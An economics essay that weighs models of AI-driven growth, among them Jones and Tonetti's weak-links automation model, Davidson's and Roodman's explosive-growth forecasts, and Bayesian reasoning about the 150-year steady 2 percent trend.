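Catch-up growth supports the case for faster frontier growth mainly by answering the objection that economies can't build and train workers fast enough. China, with more than a billion people, rebuilt its economy several times faster than frontier economies do now. If AI produced a large supply of new methods that worked as reliably as borrowed ones, construction and training would not by themselves keep growth at 2 percent. Growth of 7 or 8 percent a year for a few decades would be unprecedented at the frontier, but economies catching up to it have sustained that rate.

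Explosive growth, which Davidson defines as more than 30 percent a year, has no precedent in catch-up growth. Total output in Korea and Singapore grew by about 8.5 percent a year between 1966 and 1990. Even Korean manufacturing, one of the fastest-growing large sectors anywhere, grew by about 14 percent a year over that period, and by 20 percent a year in its best four years. At 30 percent, an economy more than doubles in three years, so a power station that took three years to build would open in an economy more than twice as large as when construction began.

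Investment would also have to work differently. With capital worth three years' output and 5 percent of it wearing out each year, Singapore's peak investment share of 47 percent lets the capital stock grow by:

0.47 ÷ 3 − 0.05 ≈ 0.107, or about 11 percent a year

For the capital stock to grow by 30 percent a year, investment would have to take 105 percent of output, which is impossible. Even if investment took the same share of output as in Singapore, machines would have to produce output worth their own cost in about 16 months instead of three years.

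## What 150 years of automation without acceleration imply for AI

Machines have been taking over human work since long before 1870. Combine harvesters replaced people who threshed grain by hand, software replaced typists and travel agents, and robots took over spot-welding in car plants. Yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year since 1870. Anyone who expects AI to speed up growth therefore needs a reason why it will when earlier automation didn't.

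In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimated how much earlier automation had contributed to growth and used the result to simulate future growth. They conclude that automation accounted for most American productivity growth since 1950. They expect further automation to make growth accelerate, though remarkably slowly.

### Weak links

In this model, making anything requires a fixed set of tasks, each of which can be done by people or machines. Doing more of one task can't make up for doing too little of another. Economists call such tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle.

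Suppose machines become infinitely good at a group of tasks that accounts for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. The model then gives:

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can replace another. If σ is 1 or higher, no task is essential and output becomes infinite. The table shows how many times larger output becomes for lower values of σ.

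| What becomes unlimited | Share of GDP | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2 percent | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work, taken as half of all labour | 33 percent | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything | 95 percent | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

In a May 2026 talk, Jones used the software example to say that infinite software would make Americans just 2 percent richer. That figure is for a σ of 0.5. With 0.3, the value he and Tonetti prefer, the gain is less than 1 percent.

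They chose a low value of σ for two reasons. First, most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and σ should be lower still because those estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks. Second, the share of business income that goes to the owners of computers and related equipment fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even as computing power grew rapidly. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their income on it.

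The 2 percent in the software example covers only what software does now. If unlimited software could also do the work of accountants and engineers, the relevant share would be much larger, as in the table's second row. The example also leaves out any new ideas that better software might help researchers find.

Weak links also operate within a single job. Jones recalls that in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said medical schools should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans. When machines take over part of a job, the rest can become more valuable. But Jones thinks wages fall when machines can do the whole job, and gives Uber drivers as an example.

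### Where past growth came from

Jones and Tonetti's first result is that automating a task adds nothing to productivity at the moment it happens. A firm replaces people with a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as they are. If a task costs $10 either by hand or by machine, switching saves nothing. But if the machine then improves 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, after 20 years the task costs about $5 by machine and still $10 by hand.

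They therefore split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline is what people's own improvement and everything unrelated to automation would add. For American private business since 1950, the numbers in percent a year are:

1.2 ≈ −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6

Nearly all the growth comes from machines improving faster than people. The official figures have already subtracted the effect of rising education, so it doesn't count here as improvement in people. Jones and Tonetti suspect that, without a computer, a graduate today would not be much better than one in 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices.

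To see what automation contributed, they imagine that firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 but that machines had kept improving at their actual rate. They estimate that machines did a third of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Without further automation, machines would have become extremely good at the original third, and people would still have done the rest. The machines' work would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero. Private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth up to 2023.

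The next table gives the results for other industries. The figures run to 2023 for private business, 2021 for agriculture and 2017 for the rest.

| Sector | Automation frozen in | Machines' advantage, points a year | TFP growth, percent a year | Share of TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 87 percent |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 28 percent |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 57 percent |
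| Retail trade | 1987 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 50 percent |
| Software | 1987 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 50 percent |
| Computers | 1987 | 9.5 | 12.8 | 20 percent |

The loss is larger for private business than for single industries mainly because the freeze lasts longer.

On this account, automation kept growth steady, which fits both Benjamin Jones and Liu's framework and the "business as usual" view.

### An AI system's estimate of automation

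Calculating the 87 percent figure requires knowing which tasks firms had automated in each decade, but no official statistics record that. Jones and Tonetti instead had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list tasks that were essential to a sector both in 1950 and today, then estimate what percentage of each task machines did in various years. They call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat the queries many times to check that the answers are consistent.

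ChatGPT's answers could be consistent and still be wrong, because much more has been written about tractors and welding robots than about how many office tasks people did by hand in 1957. The result is also very sensitive to errors. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT estimated, the machines' advantage in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the baseline accounts for 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points of growth. The method could then no longer show that automation contributed much to growth.

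The elasticity, σ, matters less, but still a lot. With σ at 0.1, the lost growth is 57 percent. At 0.5 it is 134 percent, which means productivity would have fallen. The calculation also assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks that take the most labour. The paper's argument for this assumption is Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to do well at what people find hard, such as chess, and badly at what people find easy, such as walking.

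*Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation, but the share is 87 percent in the draft from late March. It seems safer to conclude that automation contributed a large part of growth than to rely on either number.

### Simulating the future

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. They run the model with two sets of numbers.

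In a draft they mark as preliminary, Jones and Tonetti project that if AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth of income per person will rise from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075. They also project that income in 2060 will be 13 percent higher than with steady growth. The two figures don't quite fit together, because a 13 percent gain by 2060 would require growth to reach about 2.5 percent by then.

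In the faster simulation, machines throughout the economy improve relative to people as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

In the newer runs from Jones's May slides, the slower simulation hardly changes. In the faster one, the highest growth rate marked on the chart is 13 percent, up from 9.6 percent in the earlier run. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about another of Jones's talks, dates the 13 percent rate to 2040.

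In the faster simulation, growth is already 4.2 percent a year in 2020. Actual American growth has been about 2 percent, so the simulated acceleration has not happened yet. If it comes later, the date when income becomes infinite moves later too.

Growth speeds up slowly in both cases because many tasks are still done manually. In the private business figures, firms automate about 1.7 percent of the remaining manual tasks each year, so automating half of them takes 40 years. At the computer industry's rate of about 4 percent, it takes 17 years.

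How fast growth eventually becomes depends on a number Φ (phi), the percentage by which output per person rises in the long run when total output rises by 1 percent and pays for more capital and research. With n for population growth, and as long as Φ is below 1:

long-run growth of income per person = Φ × n ÷ (1 − Φ)

Jones and Tonetti set Φ at 0.95 in the slower simulation, so the feedback isn't quite strong enough to sustain itself without a growing population. If the population grows 1 percent a year, economic growth still rises to 19 percent a year, but only after a very long time. If Φ were 0.90, long-run growth would be 9 percent a year, and if it were 1 or more, growth would explode. Nobody can measure Φ precisely enough to tell these cases apart, so the slower simulation is a better guide to the next few decades than to the distant future.

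Long-run growth also depends on whether machines can do every task. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the slower simulation, the two paths look the same for the next 75 years.

### Objections to the assumptions

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that nothing in the model is specific to AI and that an economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. He was responding to an earlier version, in which output was 4 percent higher by 2040, but his objections also apply to the March draft.

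He notes that new ideas in the model improve all tasks at once, whereas real firms have strong incentives to work on whatever is holding them back. But firms had the same incentive throughout the period Jones and Tonetti measured, so the historical rate of automation already reflects those efforts. The objection is stronger if AI makes it easier than before to aim research at a particular bottleneck.

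He also suggests adding "digital workers", AI systems that firms could accumulate as they now accumulate machines. In the equations, these would behave just like capital, which can already fully replace people in any task it can do. They would change the forecast only if they improved much faster than other machines or could do tasks that other machines can't.

Another suggestion is that people and AI could do the difficult tasks together, whereas the model divides tasks sharply between people and machines. Better AI would then raise people's productivity at those tasks before it could replace them, which would weaken the bottlenecks sooner. Many people already seem to use AI this way.

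Coey's most important objection is that AI might change numbers the model holds fixed, such as how fast ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti assume the exponent φ in the equation for new ideas is −2. If AI helped researchers combine existing knowledge so well that φ rose to −1, Φ in the slower simulation would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. An increase in φ to −1.85 would be enough to raise Φ to 1.

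But this wouldn't make the explosion come soon. Jones and Tonetti offer a rough formula for the time until income becomes infinite:

years = 1 ÷ ((Φ − 1) × current growth rate)

With Φ at 1.4 and growth at 2 percent, the formula gives about 120 years. It is crude. For the faster simulation it gives 23 years, while the full model takes about 40. Still, it suggests that easier research alone would have little effect by 2050. Over the next few decades, the speed at which machines take over the remaining tasks matters most.

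### Whether AI is more general than earlier machines

Bayesian Investor disputes that the pace of past automation predicts how fast the remaining tasks will be automated. A combine harvester can't weld, so in the past each remaining task needed its own invention, but a system that can learn many different tasks could remove many weak links at once. The data Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of a change.

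He expects robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The value of σ would then matter much less, because human labor would no longer limit output. He accepts that other limits, such as energy, would remain.

This is the best explanation of why AI might differ from electricity or computers, but the timing is much less certain. Automating 90 percent of the remaining tasks in ten years would mean automating about a fifth of the remainder each year, more than ten times the historical rate. He relies mainly on measurements by METR, an organisation that tracks how long a task AI systems can complete, and assumes that the trend will carry over to physical work. But METR's tasks are mostly in software, where an AI system can easily try many times without hurting anyone.

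Jones offers self-driving cars as a warning, because people still do most of the driving more than 20 years after the American defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles. His examples of tasks likely to need people for decades include rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor replies that AI will be better than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks matter for growth. Neither prediction rests on much evidence, but the next ten years should go some way towards settling the disagreement.

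### Research that speeds up research

In some models, growth explodes before most of the economy is automated. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several fields of research, in which better software speeds up research in other fields and progress there speeds up software research. Higher output also pays for more research, as in the restored feedback loop that Davidson described in 2021. Growth explodes if these loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

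In one simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, machines do all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches infinite output within six years. Jones claims that infinite software would add only 2 percent to GDP. The results differ because Jones calculates what better software would add to today's output with everything else fixed, whereas Davidson and colleagues model its effect on the pace of invention.

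They find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if machines take over tasks fast enough. So the two models differ more in how long weak links last than in whether they exist. The six-year figure also depends on assuming that software research is already fully automated, which is itself a large step.

Research also has weak links. As Jones puts it, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. According to the literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Benjamin Jones argues that the research steps that are hardest to improve limit what AI can add to the rest. A company whose software could design a new chip in an afternoon would still have to wait for a factory to make it.

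Data could also make growth explode. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia, assumes that work produces data, and that data from one task can help automate others. It also assumes that data improve the machines already in use and don't wear out. In the model, growth then explodes in finite time, even if tasks are strongly complementary and extra data bring steeply diminishing returns, but that time could be very long. The model also allows for a periphery of industries that learn little from data produced elsewhere, and weak links would last longest in those industries.

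None of these models is supported by a historical episode in which automating research accelerated growth. Like Jones and Tonetti's own faster simulation, they show that weak links don't guarantee slow growth, but they don't show that growth is about to take off.

### American productivity so far

American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but AI seems to have had little to do with it. Çakır Melek and Gallin report that output per hour grew by 2.6 percent a year from mid-2023 to late 2024, almost as fast as in the computer boom. That period followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concludes that the pickup probably reflects causes that were at work before generative AI spread, and that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far.

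Their explanation is plausible because most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Suppose people do 5 percent of their work with AI and finish that work in three quarters of the usual time. This saves about 1.3 percent of all working hours. Spread over three years, that saving would add roughly 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which would be valuable but hard to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation.

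Data-centre construction makes the figures harder to interpret. Carollo and colleagues report that investment in buildings, chips and other equipment has risen sharply. This investment counts towards GDP when it takes place, so output can grow faster during a building boom even if AI hasn't yet made its users more productive. But firms may also be doing a lot of reorganisation that goes unrecorded, which would hide some of the gains, as in the productivity J-curve.

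A small effect after three and a half years is therefore weak evidence about the long run, as it was with electric motors. Carollo and colleagues themselves think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity.

### What it would take to exceed the computer boom

The productivity revival of 1995–2004 left output per hour about 12 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. To exceed that gain, AI would have to add half a percentage point to annual growth for more than 23 years, one point for 12 years or two points for six. If output per hour grew for nine years at 2.6 percent, its rate in 2023–24, instead of the normal 1.5 percent, the gain would be about 10 percent, slightly less than the gain from computers.

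Existing estimates of AI's effect fall on both sides of the yardstick. Aghion and Bunel's central estimate is that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to TFP growth for a decade. Once firms had added capital in response, output per hour would be about 11 percent higher, nearly the same gain as in the computer boom. Acemoglu estimates less than 0.1 points a year, which would raise output per hour by little more than 1 percent.

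The computer boom left the 150-year growth trend intact, and even a larger gain from AI might do the same. AI would clearly have taken the economy outside its past experience if GDP per person grew faster than 2.5 percent a year, the rate of 1950–1973, for more than 23 years, or by 5 or 6 percent a year for even a few years.

In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth does not noticeably accelerate for decades. By 2040 income is only 3 or 4 percent above its old trend, a much smaller gain than computers brought in nine years. Another 15 years of 2 percent growth would therefore not be evidence against this simulation. The faster simulation is much easier to test because it implies growth of about 5 percent by the mid-2020s.

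## How far 150 steady years should move a forecast

A steady record supports one theory over another only if the first theory made that record more probable. The rule for updating is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under A ÷ probability under B)

If A and B seemed equally plausible at first, and A made 150 steady years twice as probable as B did, the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of A. If both made the record equally probable, the odds don't change, however striking the record looks. The table applies this rule to four explanations, starting each at 25 percent and using invented probabilities.

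| Explanation | Probability it gave to 150 steady years | Plausibility afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Growth is in a stable mode | 80 percent | 40 percent |
| Rising schooling and research held growth up for a time | 60 percent | 30 percent |
| Growth stopped accelerating when output no longer led to more people | 60 percent | 30 percent |
| Growth is still accelerating, with random ups and downs | 2 percent | 1 percent |

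With these numbers, the record nearly rules out the fourth explanation but does little to separate the first three. Those three also have an unfair advantage, because economists worked them out after seeing the steady growth they were meant to explain. The fourth is easier to test, because it has an equation that nobody designed to fit modern growth.

### A forecast from 12,000 years of output

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted this equation to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC:

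growth rate = s × Y^0.55 + δ + random shock

Y is world output, s is the strength of the feedback from output to growth, and δ is a small gain or loss that doesn't depend on output. With an exponent of 0.55, doubling output increases the feedback term by almost 50 percent. Shocks such as plagues have lasting effects, because shrinking the economy also slows its later growth.

Davidson reports that half the futures simulated from this equation reach 30 percent growth by 2043, with an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065. The median date for infinite output is 2047. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output and treats the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks. In one of his simulations, a faster-growing economy uses up natural resources, and output collapses instead of exploding.

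He tested the equation by fitting it only to data from before a given date, simulating thousands of paths forward, and checking where actual output fell among them. The next table combines results from his article for Coefficient Giving and from Davidson's summary.

| Date | Position of actual output among the simulated paths |
|---|---|
| 1820 | 95th percentile |
| 1870 and 1913 | above the 90th percentile |
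| 1980 | 40th to 50th percentile |
| 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 | 20th to 30th percentile |

If the equation were right, these positions would be scattered evenly between 0 and 100, without runs of high or low values. No single recent result is surprising, since about a quarter of the simulated paths were lower, but four low ones in a row are more surprising. Davidson notes that the run would be less so if the equation allowed slow periods to cluster.

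Comparing the equation with a rival forecast gives a rough measure of how much this should count against it. If the simulated ranges are bell-shaped, a rival with equally wide ranges, centred exactly on what happened, would have made each of the four results only 1.25 times as probable, which favours the rival by about 2.5 to 1 over all four. If the rival's ranges were a third as wide and its errors were typical for ranges of that width, the odds would be about 27 to 1. But these odds count against the equation only if someone made the rival forecasts in advance.

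The predicted date has also moved later. With data up to 2000, Roodman's median date for infinite output was 2031, 31 years away. With data up to 2019, it was 2047, still 28 years away. The equation's median forecast for growth in 2020 was 7 percent, about twice the average of the previous two decades. Davidson built a less elegant version that starts from the actual recent growth rate. Its median date for 30 percent growth is 2082, with an 80 percent range from 2035 to 2870.

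The evidence is stronger at the frontier. When Roodman fitted the equation to French income per person, every observation after 1870 was below the predicted median, and most were between the 20th and 35th percentiles. These low results span more than a century, compared with only a few decades for world output.

### Whether falling birth rates explain the misses

Davidson's reply follows from his account of why the acceleration stopped. The equation assumes that higher output leads to more people, so it should forecast too much growth after about 1880. This could be a real explanation or an excuse for a failed model, depending on whether it fits other facts.

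The timing fits fairly well. French income fell behind the forecasts at about the time the link between output and population broke in rich countries. World output fell behind much later, after birth rates had also dropped in many poorer countries. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Coefficient Giving.

An earlier forecast failed for the same reason. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and announced, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. When Roodman fitted his own equation to population alone, using data up to 2019, the median date was 2175. He thinks this is so much later than his date for output probably because birth rates fell unexpectedly.

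However, falling birth rates can't explain why the equation's estimates were too low for 1820, 1870 and 1913. Those errors suggest that the Industrial Revolution changed the process in a way the equation doesn't describe. Davidson also offered his explanation after the slowdown, so it deserves less credit than a prediction would.

The reply also means that 2043 is not a forecast for the present economy, since it limits the equation to periods when output creates more workers. That feedback would have to restart first, perhaps because machines replace people, and data on past output cannot show when that will happen. Davidson accepts this. For someone who expects AI to start raising growth in three decades, he suggests adding about 30 years to the adjusted date of 2082, which gives roughly 2110.

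Falling birth rates explain the recent misses reasonably well, but citing them to dismiss the misses while still quoting 2043 is making an excuse.

### Counting years or counting research

A much simpler calculation ignores the causes of growth. Assume that the growth rate has not changed in 150 years, that each year carries the same unknown chance of a lasting change, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 100 percent was equally plausible at the start. The steady years make high values implausible. A 2 percent yearly chance, for example, would have produced 150 years without a change only about 5 percent of the time, while a 0.2 percent chance would have done so 74 percent of the time. After averaging over all the possible values, the result is approximately:

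chance of a change = future trials ÷ (past trials + future trials)

For the next 75 years this is 75 ÷ 225, or one third.

But if new discoveries change the growth rate, it makes more sense to count each unit of research as a trial than each year. Suppose annual research effort has grown by 4 percent a year and continues to. The next 75 years will then contain 18 times as much research as the last 150, and the chance that the growth rate changes in that time is 18 ÷ 19, or about 95 percent.

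Both figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. The same record gives one third or 95 percent depending on what counts as a trial, and we can't determine from the record which way of counting to use. The table adds two more. Its last column uses the Jeffreys prior, a common alternative starting assumption that gives more weight to very small chances of change.

| What counts as a trial | All chances equally plausible at first | Jeffreys prior |
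|---|---|---|
| Each year | 33 percent | 18 percent |
| Each doubling of annual research effort, at 4 percent growth | 33 percent | 18 percent |
| Each unit of research, if annual effort stays constant from now on | 75 percent | 50 percent |
| Each unit of research, if annual effort keeps growing by 4 percent | 95 percent | 77 percent |

How much evidence 150 steady years provide also depends on whether we count years or research. If research effort grew 4 percent a year, about half of all the research in that period took place in the last 18 years, and less than 1 percent in the first 30. Anyone counting research would therefore learn almost nothing from the steady growth of the late nineteenth century. Counting doublings of research effort gives the same answer as counting years, because effort that grows at a constant rate doubles at regular intervals.

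Davidson thinks calendar time matters because some causes of slowdowns, such as pandemics and rulers, last for a roughly fixed number of years. Research seems the better clock if the next change depends on an invention. Even then, the 95 percent figure requires research effort to grow 19-fold by the end of the 75 years, and Charles Jones's account of schooling and research gives good reason to doubt that it will.

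"Change" in this calculation means any lasting change, including a fall to 1 percent growth as well as a rise to 30 percent, so a 95 percent chance of change is compatible with expecting stagnation. The assumption that growth has not changed so far is also questionable, because growth roughly doubles in a series that follows Britain until 1900 and then the United States. If that counts as one change in 150 years, the chance of another in the next 75 is about 55 percent when each year is treated as a trial. The tests for breaks could also have missed a change of half a percentage point or more.

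### Davidson's ignorance story

The "ignorance story" that Davidson describes is meant for people who distrust the equation, the theories behind it and both clocks. In this story, they have as much reason to doubt the steady trend as the older acceleration, because they can't explain either one. The reasonable response is to give some probability to steady growth, some to explosive growth, and some to paths that no current model describes.

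On this view, nobody knows enough to confidently rule out explosive growth. They would have to be sure either that sufficiently capable AI won't arrive by 2100, or that every model in which such AI causes explosive growth is wrong.

Davidson thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that such AI will arrive in time, and more than a one in three chance that it would then cause explosive growth. Multiplying these gives at least 10 percent, which he suggests as a minimum for others too. His own estimate is about 30 percent. These numbers depend on his judgements about AI, so someone who knew nothing about the causes of growth would have no particular reason to adopt them.

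The ignorance story is more convincing as a criticism of very confident forecasts. Davidson examined two statistical forecasts based on income data since 1900. They put average growth up to 2100 at about 2 percent, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, so 30 percent growth would be more than 25 standard deviations above the average. But both methods assume that growth varies around a fixed long-run rate, and they would have assumed this even if the data had shown growth speeding up. The tiny probability they give to 30 percent growth therefore comes mainly from that assumption, not from the steady record.

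### Why recent data deserve more weight

Defenders of the steady trend can reply that the data since 1870 are far better than the ancient estimates. Roodman uses an uncertainty indicator of 1 percent for 2000, 25 percent for 1700 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC, and gives the oldest figures only a third of the weight of modern ones. When he raised or lowered all the estimates in line with this indicator, the date for infinite output moved only to 2043 or 2050. Measurement error therefore has little effect on the date if the equation is right. The larger problem is that better figures might show no acceleration before 1500, which would cast doubt on the equation itself.

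Old data may also be less relevant, even if accurate. Davidson tried giving an observation from 1820 about half the weight of one from 2000, and an observation from 3000 BC less than a quarter. This moved his adjusted date from 2082 to about 2090. Leaving out old data entirely has a larger effect. The estimated chance of explosive growth by 2100 stayed above 50 percent when he fitted Roodman's equation to data starting in 1300 or earlier, but not when the data started in 1600.

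Recent data seem the most relevant for forecasting the next ten or twenty years, because people will probably still do most of the work and research. Over 75 years, that may no longer be true, because an economy in which machines had replaced workers could resemble the one before 1880 more than today's. The weight that older data deserve in a 75-year forecast depends on how likely that is.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

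The next table shows how well several possible observations fit the three main views of growth.

| Observation | Stable mode | Fading research inputs | Interrupted acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stays near 2 percent for 20 years while people do most research and research effort keeps growing | likely | likely | likely |
| Growth stays near 2 percent for several decades after research effort stops growing | likely | unlikely | unlikely |
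| Growth gradually fades as research effort levels off | unlikely | likely | likely, if machines don't replace people |
| Machines do nearly all work and research, but growth stays near 2 percent | likely | unlikely | unlikely |
| Machines do nearly all work and research, and growth keeps rising | unlikely | likely | likely |

We would learn little from another 20 years like the last 150, because all three views predict them. The last two columns are also nearly the same. Jones and Davidson use much the same theory of research and differ mainly in what they expect machines to do and how soon. Growth figures can't settle that disagreement until machines have replaced far more human work, so evidence about automation is more useful for now.

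A sudden rise in growth would count against a permanent 2 percent trend, but it alone would not show that the old acceleration had resumed. In Hanson's theory, growth jumps to a new rate and stays there, while in Davidson's it keeps rising until something else limits it. Output would have to double several more times after the rise began before we could tell the two theories apart.

Some evidence could arrive earlier. According to Davidson, the economist William Nordhaus proposed seven tests of whether information technology was leading towards explosive growth, using trends in productivity, wages, capital's share of income, and the price and quantity of capital. In American data up to 2014, five tests gave evidence against explosive growth. In the other two, the trends were moving towards it, but so slowly that they would reach it only around 2100 if they continued. These results led Davidson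 to lower his probability of explosive growth before 2040, but not his probability for the second half of the century. Repeating the tests with data from the 2020s would be more informative than waiting for total output to change.

Roodman's original equation will be easier to judge by 2065, because it gives growth only a 10 percent chance of staying below 30 percent until then. If growth does stay below 30 percent, the odds will shift almost tenfold from the equation toward a theory under which that outcome was nearly certain. Davidson's adjusted version gives the same outcome a better than even chance, so the odds would shift against it by less than a factor of two.
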